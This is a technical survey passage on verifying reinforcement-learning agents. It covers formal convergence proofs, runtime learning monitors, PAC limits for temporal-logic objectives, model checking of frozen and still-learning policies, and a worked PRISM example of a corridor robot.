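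Early work concerned planning rather than learning. *CertRL* (2020) formalised convergence proofs in Coq for value iteration and policy iteration, two ways to compute a policy from a known MDP. Its motivation was that safe RL methods usually assume that the learning algorithm is implemented correctly. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) then proved in Coq Dvoretzky's general result about noisy step-by-step estimates. This result was a natural starting point for proving that Q-learning converges, but for the usual form of the algorithm, one also has to show that the learning rates at the visits to each state-action pair add up to infinity, which Zhang calls highly nontrivial to formalise. He took a different approach and produced the first formal proof that Q-learning converges when it learns from one continuous run.

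Formal proofs now cover regret as well. Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean* proves regret bounds for UCB and for a simpler algorithm that explores for a fixed time and then commits to one action. Faber's *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) verifies UCB in another proof assistant.

The work is also becoming much easier. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could not yet reliably turn theorems into formal statements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since produced the Lean formalisation that accompanies the bandit paper *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026). Separate instances of the model compared the formal version with the paper, and the human authors reviewed the resulting reports. This comparison matters because Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not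 that the formal statement matches what people intended.

The main benefit of the formal proof for someone verifying an agent is an exact list of assumptions to compare with the real system. It does not weaken those assumptions, and it covers only the mathematical algorithm, so the program that runs on the car still needs its own verification.

### Monitoring progress in operation

If a theorem cannot give a useful number in advance, the remaining option is to measure progress while the agent learns. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that there is no straightforward way to measure convergence. The total reward over recent runs is only an estimate, and it can fall while the agent is correctly adapting to a changed environment.

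In *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho designed three monitors that use more information. Their example is a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts per night. The state is the hour and the car's location, which gives 18 states and 54 state-action pairs. The reward ranges from 0 to 3, depending on the severity of the crime the patrol finds.

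The first monitor checks how well the agent has learned its environment. It records every transition, uses these records to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, and computes the value of the current policy in every state. It also estimates the bias and standard deviation of these values. The requirement holds when, in all 18 states, the bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2%. (These percentages follow the paper's formula; its explanation swaps them.) When the monitor first reported success in a simulation with known true values, the actual errors were smaller than the estimated bias.

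This monitor returns "unverified" until the agent has tried every action in every state at least once, because the formulas need data on each state-action pair. An agent that sensibly avoids a dangerous action will therefore never pass. One visit is also very little evidence. After a single trip through the short corridor, the observed collision rate is exactly 0 or 1, so the data have no spread from which to estimate the error. The formulas also leave out a term that becomes negligible only when every pair has many visits.

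The second monitor compares the current policy with the best one. It uses 5% of the recorded transitions to find a policy that looks optimal and the other 95% to evaluate it, because using the same data for both would favour actions whose value the agent overestimates. The monitor then computes a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the current policy's value to the best value. In the patrol example, the lower end must be at least 50% and the upper end at least 70% in every state. Only the first threshold is a guarantee, since the second just means that a ratio of 70% is consistent with the data. The ratio can also overstate how good the current policy is, because the policy found from 5% of the data may be worse than the true optimum. The 95% confidence level applies to one state at one time, so an error somewhere is more likely when 18 states are checked repeatedly.

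The third monitor predicts how long the agent will need to evaluate a policy after the policy or rewards change. If the agent updated all its estimates at once, each update would multiply the difference between successive estimates by at most 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5 this factor is 0.625, and 11 updates would bring the largest possible initial difference, 6, below 0.05. The agent actually updates only the pair it has just visited, so the monitor multiplies the number of updates by the time between visits to the least visited pair. For a fixed patrol schedule it predicted 62 transitions, and about 30 were enough in the simulation. The prediction was cautious here, but Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho acknowledge that the step from full updates to single visits is a rough assumption that does not hold in general. If the environment has changed, the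 monitor first has to learn the new transition probabilities.

### Learning from temporal-logic objectives

The requirements on the final policy have so far been about rewards. It would be more direct to give the learner a logical formula and ask for the policy most likely to satisfy it. Researchers often use linear temporal logic (LTL) for this. LTL has the operators F, G and U but no P operator, and each formula describes a single run.

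One natural guarantee is PAC, or "probably approximately correct". The user chooses ε and δ, and the algorithm must return, with confidence at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best. It must do this in every MDP, within a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such an algorithm exists only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, which excludes both F goal and G ¬hazard.

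Their proof uses two environments that look alike. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the two actions have swapped roles. The right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, but until the agent has seen one of these transitions it can only guess. The probability of seeing none in N attempts is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which leads to the bound

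N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 attempts if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no number of attempts is enough for every environment, even with a simulator in which it can try any action in any state.

A time limit removes the problem. If the agent has to reach the goal within ten steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.00001, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by less than any reasonable ε. Extra knowledge also helps. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that works if the user supplies the smallest transition probability in the MDP, and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) obtains a PAC guarantee with one additional parameter.

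Discounted logics, a third approach, discount later events as RL discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the right action in the example has a discounted value of about 0.91 if p = 0.1, but only 0.0001 if p is one in a million. As with a time limit, the cases that are hardest to learn have little effect on the value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalises this idea by showing that an objective is PAC-learnable if a procedure can compute closer and closer approximations of its value, as is possible for discounted rewards. Delgrange argues that one discounted logic is PAC-learnable and keeps much of LTL's expressive power, and that RL researchers have largely overlooked it.

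Discounting changes the requirement. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so an agent can score almost perfectly on a discounted version of G ¬hazard and still be certain to have an accident eventually. For a robot that will run for years, a long but explicit time limit is usually closer to what its designer wants. The designer can also train with a discounted objective and then check the original formula on a model of the environment. The result of Yang and colleagues concerns learning from samples, so a model checker can still compute the probability of F goal when the transition probabilities are known.

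## Freezing the policy and checking the result

The most common way to verify a learning agent is to freeze its policy after training and check the frozen version before release. If the policy is memoryless, the model checker only has to analyse an ordinary Markov chain.

For the corridor robot, freezing means the counts n and f stop changing, so the robot chooses the same corridor on every trip. If the designers freeze it before its first trip, its estimate stays at 0.10 and it always takes the short corridor. With p = 0.1, the probability of two or more collisions in ten trips is then 0.264. If they freeze it after one trial trip that ends in a collision, its estimate stays at 0.182, so it always takes the slow corridor and that probability is 0.

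Freezing can also shrink the model. The MDP for the ten trips has 22 states: eleven without a collision (one before the first trip and one after each trip), ten with one collision, and a single state for two or more. A robot that always takes the slow corridor can reach only the eleven states without a collision, so a program that explores from the initial state never builds the others. A robot that always takes the short corridor can reach all 22, so freezing that policy does not reduce the number of states.

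### Building the chain from a trained policy

COOL-MC is a tool that connects trained policies to Storm in this way. Its original version, from 2022, treated every policy as if it always took its most probable action. Many RL algorithms produce policies that choose at random, however, and Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to cover them. The user supplies an MDP of the environment, a trained policy π and a PCTL formula. The method then works as follows:

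1. Start in the initial state and query the policy for the probability of each action.
2. Keep the actions with a probability above zero, and add every state that they can lead to.
3. Do the same in each new state until no new states appear.
4. Combine the policy's probabilities with those of the MDP, so that the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).
5. Pass the chain to Storm, which computes the probability in the formula.

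In Gross and Spieker's small example, the policy in state 1 chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7, and never chooses to stay put. "Up" leads to state 2 with probability 0.2, and "down" never leads there. The chain therefore moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons affects only the time per query. But it requires a memoryless policy and discrete states and actions, and someone has to write the MDP.

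### How much smaller the chain is

Gross and Spieker tested the method on three games, with policies trained by PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Crazy Climber a climber dodges falling objects, and in Avoidance an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They compared the results with two baselines. One follows only the policy's most probable action in each state, and the other analyses the full MDP without the policy.

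| Property | Most probable action only | Trained policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

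The full MDP gives only a bound over all policies. At least one policy gets the chicken across the road every time, but the trained policy succeeds 70% of the time.

In all three games, the chain for the trained policy has exactly as many states as the full MDP. This is probably because a network of this kind usually gives every action a positive probability, so every state reachable in the MDP remains reachable in the chain. Gross and Spieker write that the full MDP has more states and more transitions, but their figures support this only for transitions (in Avoidance, 1,529,185 for the MDP and 892,165 for the chain). The chain also takes much longer to build than the MDP, presumably because the program must query the network in every state. Storm's own computation takes a negligible part of the time.

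Following only the most probable action gives much smaller chains, but on Crazy Climber it gives the opposite answer to the policy as trained. If the climber always takes its most probable action, its probability of colliding is 0.0. The trained policy sometimes takes another action, and in a run with no time limit, even a small risk per step can add up to a certain collision. Each result is correct for the policy it describes, so designers need to verify the version they will release.

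The reduction in model size is clearest when the policy picks one action in each state and the model offers many. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network to plan the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Each year, the network chooses one of four measures for each bridge, from doing nothing to full replacement. A budget that renews every four years limits these choices to at most 63 combinations per state. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, while the chain for the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds.

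The probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years came out at 3.55%. Storm could still analyse the full MDP in this case, and it found that the lowest possible probability is 0. The trained policy almost never used up its budget, so it nearly always had money left that it could have spent on repairs. Its reward favoured cheap actions as well as survival. (Gross made up many of the deterioration rates, so the 3.55% describes the model and not real bridges.)

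*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) gives a reason to train a policy, which is that computing an optimal one becomes infeasible for larger MDPs. The three-bridge model is small enough for Storm to find a policy that never lets a bridge fail, whereas the trained policy sometimes does. With ten bridges, each state would have 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, combinations of measures before the budget rules some out. A frozen policy removes this source of growth by picking one combination in each state. The 10<sup>10</sup> combinations of bridge conditions remain, unless the policy makes most of them unreachable.

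### Continuous states

A program cannot list every state of a pendulum, because the angle and speed are real numbers. Rounding them does not help much. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) tried listing every state to three decimal places but could not get past six time steps, because longer runs took over five hours.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead group the states into boxes. For the pendulum, each box combines a range of angles with a range of speeds. A neural network controller picks one action in each state, and with probability 0.2 a fault makes the pendulum carry out that action twice.

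The algorithm first determines which actions the network chooses within a box. It adds a layer whose output is negative where the network chooses a given action and positive where it does not, then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the box. The network chooses the action everywhere in the box if the upper bound is below zero, and nowhere in the box if the lower bound is above zero. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the check.

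Once the network's action is the same throughout a box, the algorithm computes a new box that contains every possible next state. The boxes become the states of a finite MDP. If the network acts differently in different parts of a box, the MDP includes a choice between those parts, and the model checker assumes the worst one. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from any starting state in the box.

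Bacci and Parker computed such bounds over seven time steps for the pendulum and for a cart that balances a pole. The pendulum needed about 160,000 boxes at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of further splitting, which revealed additional starting regions where failure is impossible. The cart needed up to 75,000 boxes. The computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart.

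A policy that chooses actions at random can give an action different probabilities in different states of the same group. To handle this, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a range for each action's probability within a group, which gives an interval MDP. If a range is too wide, their algorithm splits the group.

Suppose a neural network controls the corridor robot and reads a sensor before each trip. For every reading in some region, it takes the short corridor with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. If p = 0.1, the risk of a collision on each trip is between 0.02 and 0.05, and the upper bound for two or more collisions in ten trips is 0.086. Now suppose the actual readings always fall in a part of the region where the network takes the short corridor with a probability of at most 0.3. Treating that part separately lowers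 the bound to 0.035 but makes the model larger.

In the experiments, the bound on the probability of failure depended heavily on the grouping. For an agent that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, rectangular groups gave a bound of 0.63. Octagonal groups with the same settings gave a bound of 0, which proves that the policy is safe, and the computation took 33 minutes instead of 30. For a cruise controller over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes to 0.031 after about two and a half hours. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe, since it may come entirely from the grouping.

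These were typically the longest periods that Bacci and Parker could check within a three-hour limit, and for a pendulum they managed six steps. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, while those for the bridges had four layers of 512. Bacci's thesis also covers unlimited time, but without probabilities, by computing the set of states the controller can reach until it stops growing.

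### Single decisions and whole runs

Most tools for verifying neural networks check only a single decision by the network. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and distinguish it from multi-step verification, which checks whole runs in an environment.

In their example, a robot with a laser sensor faces an obstacle, and the network gives scores y<sub>0</sub>, y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> to going forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Let X be the set of all sensor readings within a given error of the true one. The robot never drives forward into the obstacle if

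max(y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) > y<sub>0</sub> for every reading in X

General tools for neural networks can carry out this check without a model of the environment. Exact methods, one of the two main approaches described by Landers and Doryab (2023) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, translate the network into linear constraints. The common ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a solver has to consider two cases for each neuron. With 50 such neurons, there can be 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>15</sup>.

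Approximate methods propagate ranges through the network. For a neuron that computes 2x + 8y, with x and y both between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 10. This is fast, but it can ignore how quantities depend on each other. For example, simple range arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. If the final ranges show that forward never has the highest score, the decision is safe. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the tool usually splits the set of readings and tries again.

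Checking every decision is enough for a rule such as "never shift down in first gear", but not for a limit on the probability of an accident. The quality of individual decisions can also be a poor guide to the outcome. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes small networks that drive a taxi around a grid, with weights written by large language models. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet they completed both of the taxi's jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. Another network, which had to finish both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel, chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met this requirement with probability 0.

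Tools for checking single decisions are far more mature. Marzari and colleagues compared them on small control tasks and aircraft collision avoidance, and found that range-based methods scale better than exact solvers. The range-based tools α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl did particularly well. Other tools look for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes to find the whole unsafe region, while a sampling-based method found about 90% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

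Only three of the methods in their classification handle whole runs, and that task has no standard benchmarks. Rare accidents over long periods are an open problem. Transformers are too, because their attention mechanism does not fit the piecewise-linear methods that work for ReLU networks.

Recurrent networks pose a further difficulty, especially for agents that adapt. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its behavior can change with experience even with frozen weights. Similarly, the corridor robot's rule stays fixed while its counts change. COOL-MC requires a memoryless policy, which excludes recurrent networks. Marzari and colleagues report that existing methods either replace the hidden state with a finite approximation or assume known dynamics, and may scale poorly. Simple approximations can also include hidden states that no real history produces,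 which leads to false alarms.

### What the certificate covers

A successful check certifies one policy for one requirement in one model of the environment, and a change can easily invalidate it. In the taxi experiments, a network with 37.9% optimal actions met the fuel requirement with probability 1. Editing the network raised its share of optimal actions to 98.4%, a great improvement by the usual measure. Only a new model check revealed that the probability of meeting the fuel requirement had fallen below 1. Another round of edits, guided by that result, brought the probability back to 1.

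A verification result may also not hold after the task changes. All six networks written for two taxi jobs completed them with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed the two failures, because its runs ended after the second job.

The model may also be wrong from the start. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) applies the method to policies that run on quantum computers, whose hardware makes random errors (noise). The result is exact if the policy was trained under the modelled noise, but only an idealised approximation if it was trained on real hardware with unknown noise.

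These limits are acceptable for many systems. Most deployed RL systems already run with frozen policies, and an agent has little to learn after release if it plays a game or controls a machine whose behavior hardly changes. Bacci and Parker point out that checking the policy after training places no restrictions on how the agent trains or acts. Designers can use any algorithm, discard policies that fail and release one that passes. The result also remains reproducible because the network no longer changes.

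Freezing can also make an agent less safe. The corridor robot meets a limit of 0.15 on the probability of two or more collisions if it keeps learning, but not if its designers freeze it before the first trip, because it then no longer reacts to a collision. However, an agent can react without learning. The MDP already records the number of collisions, so a frozen policy could take the short corridor until the first collision and the slow one from then on, which would make a second collision impossible. Designers can write such a reaction in advance if they know which events the agent should react to.

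Delgrange objects to the whole approach, which he calls "train-then-verify". He considers it "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" where environments change, goals evolve and agents have to keep adapting within their constraints. He wants verification to run alongside learning and continuously measure how well the agent's model fits the real environment. For example, if traffic in a warehouse changed and a delivery robot's safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject risky updates or send the robot to collect more data.

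Delgrange's objection is strongest when updates are frequent and checks are slow. The longest check of the cruise controller took almost three hours for seven steps of driving, while Cursor Tab completes a full update cycle in two hours or less. The objection is weaker for the bridge network, which would need only another minute of checking if its owners retrained it once a year. Delgrange's alternative is still a research agenda, and he acknowledges that existing methods for certifying each update need a lot of data.

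## Writing the learner's memory into the model

Designers can verify an agent that keeps learning by making its memory part of the model. Each state then records both where the agent is and what it has learned. Learning updates become ordinary transitions, and the agent and environment together form an ordinary Markov chain.

### The product of environment and learner

Take an MDP of the environment with transition probabilities P(s, a, s′). The learner adds a set of possible memories, an initial memory m<sub>0</sub> and two rules:

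- σ(a | s, m) is the probability that a learner with memory m takes action a in state s.
- U(m, s, a, s′) is the learner's memory after action a has led from s to s′.

For an epsilon-greedy Q-learning agent, m is the table of Q values, σ favours the action with the highest entry, and U changes one entry. The states of the product chain are pairs (s, m), and its transition probabilities are

P<sub>×</sub>((s, m), (s′, m′)) = Σ<sub>a</sub> σ(a | s, m) · P(s, a, s′) · [m′ = U(m, s, a, s′)]

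The last bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If the update involves chance, the probability of m′ replaces the bracket. This happens, for example, when a network trains on a random sample of its past experience, and m then includes the stored experience. Every run then has the same probability in the product as when the real learner acts in the modelled environment.

Model checkers already use this construction for requirements that need memory, such as "visit A and then B". They combine the environment with a small automaton that tracks progress. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) includes a PRISM model of this kind, in which a single command updates both the environment and the automaton.

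The construction can fail if m omits something that the next update depends on. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, point out that the sequence of Q-tables is not a Markov chain by itself, because the next update also depends on where the agent is. The table and the latest transition together do form a Markov chain, and its transition probabilities stay the same over time if the learning rate is constant. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) studies Q-learning whose learning rate depends on how often the agent has tried each action, and there the probabilities change from step to step. Adding the visit counts and the step number to m removes this dependence on time, but these counters grow without limit, so the model is finite only for a fixed period of service.

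Zhang and Xie prove that with a small enough constant learning rate, the distribution of the table converges exponentially fast, but its average differs from the correct values by an amount roughly proportional to the rate. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves a similar convergence for a version that updates all entries at once. Because the table itself can keep fluctuating forever, a requirement that every estimate eventually stays within 0.01 of its correct value may fail, although the share of time that the estimates spend within 0.01 still has a definite long-run value. The product also covers agents that act on their tables, but Zhang and Xie's convergence theorem does not, because it assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy while the table changes.

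### The corridor robot as a Markov chain

The corridor robot's memory consists of n, its number of short trips, and f, its number of collisions. The environment only has to record t, the number of trips so far. In the language of PRISM, the product looks like this:

```
dtmc
const double p = 0.1;

module corridor_robot
  t : [0..10] init 0;
  n : [0..10] init 0;
  f : [0..2]  init 0;

  // estimate at most 0.15: short corridor
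  [] t<10 & f<2 & 20*(1+f) <= 3*(10+n) ->
       p   : (t'=t+1) & (n'=n+1) & (f'=f+1)
     + 1-p : (t'=t+1) & (n'=n+1);

  // estimate above 0.15: slow corridor
  [] t<10 & f<2 & 20*(1+f) > 3*(10+n) -> (t'=t+1);

  // service over, or two collisions
  [] t=10 | f=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The condition 20(1 + f) ≤ 3(10 + n) is the robot's rule (1 + f)/(10 + n) ≤ 0.15, rewritten in whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. The query P=? [ F f=2 ] returns the probability of two collisions.

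The three variables have 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 combinations of values, but only 51 are reachable from the initial state. Combinations with more short trips than total trips, for example, are unreachable. A model checker needs only the reachable combinations, as *Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

This chain is small enough to solve by hand. Let q = 1 − p. The robot has two collisions only if the first one comes on trip 4 or later, since an earlier one sends it to the slow corridor for good. Suppose the first collision is on trip k. This has probability q<sup>k−1</sup>p. The robot then makes 10 − k more trips, all through the short corridor unless it collides again, so the probability of another collision is 1 − q<sup>10−k</sup>. A first collision on trip 10 leaves no time for another, so k runs from 4 to 9:

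Σ<sub>k=4…9</sub> q<sup>k−1</sup> p (1 − q<sup>10−k</sup>) = Σ<sub>k=4…9</sub> q<sup>k−1</sup> p − 6pq<sup>9</sup>

The remaining sum is the probability that the first collision falls on one of the trips 4 to 9, which is q<sup>3</sup> − q<sup>9</sup>. The probability of two collisions is therefore

q<sup>3</sup> − q<sup>9</sup> − 6pq<sup>9</sup>

For p = 0.1 this is 0.729 − 0.387 − 0.232 ≈ 0.109, so the robot meets the limit of 0.15. The result covers all ten trips and every way the robot's estimate can change. Neither of the simpler approaches could establish this, because the bound over all policies and the figure for a robot that its designers freeze before the first trip are both 0.264, which is above the limit.

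### How quickly the product grows

Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that an MDP can be checked in time polynomial in its size. For a learner, that size is the problem, because each extra bit of memory can double the number of states.

Learners that only keep counts are the easiest case. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, each of which can succeed or fail, and tries them up to 100 times in total. Its memory consists of four counts that add up to at most 100, which gives C(104, 4) = 4,598,126 possibilities, few enough for a model checker to handle. With three options there are about 1.7 billion, and with five about 4.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

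A table of Q values can add far more states to the model. For an environment with ten states and four actions, the table has 40 entries. At 8 bits per entry, there are 2<sup>320</sup> possible tables, or about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup>. The agent can reach only some of these, but rounding each entry to 8 bits does not by itself make the number of reachable tables small.

Perhaps for this reason, published model checks of agents that are still learning seem to be rare. Researchers more often check a frozen policy. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), for example, extracted a Markov chain from a Q-learning agent after training.

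Hao, Song and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Model Checking Multi-agent Behaviors in Dispersion Games Using Counter Abstraction*, came closer to checking a running learner. Their agents repeatedly choose among several actions and try not to choose the same one as others. Under the simpler of two rules, an agent that was alone in its choice repeats it, and the others pick at random among the actions that either no agent or more than one agent chose. The model checker proved that agents with this rule always end up spread out, and it computed the exact average number of rounds they need. However, these agents remember only the previous round, far less than a table of values built up over a long period.

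### Coarser memory and merged states

One way to shrink the product is to record less of what the learner knows. The corridor robot's count n matters only after a first collision, and then all that matters is whether n is at least 4. The model could therefore stop counting at 4 and still give exactly 0.109.

Stopping at 3 would lose something that matters. After a first collision, a robot with n = 3 takes the slow corridor and one with n = 4 takes the short one, but both would now have the same record, "at least 3". To stay on the safe side, the modeller can leave the choice of corridor open whenever the record reads "at least 3" after a collision. The chain becomes an MDP, and the model checker assumes the worst. The highest probability of two collisions is then

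q<sup>2</sup> − q<sup>9</sup> − 7pq<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.151

This is a valid upper bound, but it is just above the limit of 0.15, so the verification fails even though the robot is safe enough. If the modeller instead picked one of the two corridors for both robots, the model would no longer match the real agent. Designers can avoid both problems by building the learner with a coarse memory, which makes the small model exact but may make the agent learn less well.

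Merging equivalent states (bisimulation minimisation) loses no accuracy for the requirement being checked. In 27 of the corridor chain's 51 states, the robot has switched to the slow corridor for good. It will never have a second collision, so these states can be merged into one. Removing every distinction that doesn't affect the probability of two collisions leaves 17 states, fewer than the 22 in the MDP without the learner.

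The saving can be far larger when a model contains many identical parts. Hao and colleagues merged states that differ only in which agent chose which action. With ten agents and ten actions, this reduces 10<sup>10</sup> combinations to 92,378. They prove that the merging preserves the probability of every property that does not refer to individual agents.

Merging works only for the requirement it was designed for. The 17-state chain gives the right probability of two collisions, but it can no longer show how many slow trips the robot makes. Merging also depends on finding equivalent states. In a neural network, two slightly different sets of weights usually lead to slightly different behavior later, so an exact method would merge very little.

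### Simulating whole periods of service

Statistical model checking avoids listing the states. A program starts the learner with its initial memory, simulates its whole period of service and records whether the run satisfied the requirement. It then resets the memory and starts again. The method needs only the learner's code and a simulator of the environment.

The number of runs needed to estimate a probability does not depend on the size of the learner's memory. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate it to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. An estimate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, whether the learner stores two counts or a billion weights. Running the corridor robot that many times is trivial and would be enough to distinguish 0.109 from 0.15.

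However, as *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) notes, statistical model checking gives only a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, so the result is no longer certain. This matters most when the probability limit is very low. Confirming with 95% confidence that the gearbox meets its limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> on the probability of exceeding 6000 RPM takes about 300,000 runs with no violations.

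Each run can also take a long time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) compares a simulation of simple agents with a version in which a large language model controls one of them. The researchers estimated the share of "happy" agents over 60 steps, and 20 runs of each version were enough because the results varied so little. Those 20 runs took about 2 seconds in total for the original model and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, for the version with the language model. At that speed, 18,445 runs one after another would take about 95 days. The language model in this experiment did not learn, but a learner that needs as much computation for each decision would be at least as slow.

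Requirements without a time limit are also difficult to check by simulation, because no simulation can run forever. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) solves this problem for finite Markov chains. Its program checks each run for signs that it has entered a set of states it can never leave, and can then stop the run early. The method requires the smallest transition probability in the chain. It also relies on runs returning to the same states, which never happens with a learner whose counts keep growing. For such an agent, the practical choice is to check requirements over a limited period of service.

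Simulation is also harder when the model leaves choices open, because the program then has to find the worst policy as well as estimate the probability under it. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds Q-learning into the checker to do that search. The search took up to 173 seconds on models with at most 529 states. When the learner is instead the system being verified, it makes all the choices, so ordinary simulation is enough.

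### Sampling runs or sampling snapshots

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses a Bayesian form of statistical model checking during training. After s episodes that satisfy the requirement and v that violate it, a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1 describes the unknown probability of success. The confidence that this probability is at least 0.85 is the share of the distribution above 0.85. Twenty-four successful episodes with no violations are enough for 98% confidence.

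In one experiment, an agent learns over 60,000 episodes to follow a moving particle without coming too close too often. The learning algorithm adjusts how much it emphasises safety over reward according to its current confidence. Every 1,000 episodes, Belzner and Wirsing also freeze the policy and test it on up to 1,000 further episodes. Confidence in the frozen policies rises during training, but Belzner and Wirsing report that the algorithm may still produce policies that violate the requirement.

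Each frozen test concerns one snapshot of the agent. The confidence inside the training loop is harder to interpret, because it is calculated from episodes pooled across changing policies, while the Beta formula assumes a constant probability of success. Neither figure is the probability that the agent behaves acceptably throughout its learning. Estimating that requires counting each whole training run of 60,000 episodes as one sample, and Belzner and Wirsing made five such runs. Even if all five had met some requirement on the whole of training, the Beta calculation would give 95% confidence only that the probability of meeting it is at least 0.61.

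### Bayes-adaptive MDPs

The product chain still needs a value for p. If p is unknown, the model can instead use a probability distribution over the possible values of p. A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes this distribution, called the belief, in its state.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, define the state as the environment state s together with the history so far, which determines the belief b. The transition probability is an average over everything the environment might be:

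P<sup>+</sup>((s, b), a, (s′, b′)) = E<sub>b</sub>[P(s, a, s′)]

Here b′ is the result of updating b by Bayes' rule after the agent sees action a lead from s to s′. Transitions to any other belief have probability 0. In a finite environment with a suitable prior, counts of the observed transitions contain all the information in the history, so the model can store the counts instead of the history, which greatly reduces the number of states.

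All the probabilities in this model are known, even though those of the environment are not. An agent that wants to maximise discounted reward can therefore plan with the usual Bellman equation:

V\*(s, b) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> E<sub>b</sub>[P(s, a, s′)] · (r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′, b′))

For the probability of reaching a goal, the rewards and the discount factor drop out, and goal states have the value 1.

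The corridor robot's own estimate, (1 + f)/(10 + n), is the probability of a collision on its next short trip under a Beta prior with parameters 1 and 9. In the PRISM code, this fraction replaces p and everything else stays the same.

The answer also follows from the formula for a known p, by averaging each term over the prior. The average of q<sup>k</sup> is 9/(9 + k), so q<sup>3</sup> becomes 3/4 and q<sup>9</sup> becomes 1/2. Since pq<sup>9</sup> = q<sup>9</sup> − q<sup>10</sup>, its average is 1/2 − 9/19 = 1/38. The probability of two collisions is

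3/4 − 1/2 − 6/38 = 7/76 ≈ 0.092

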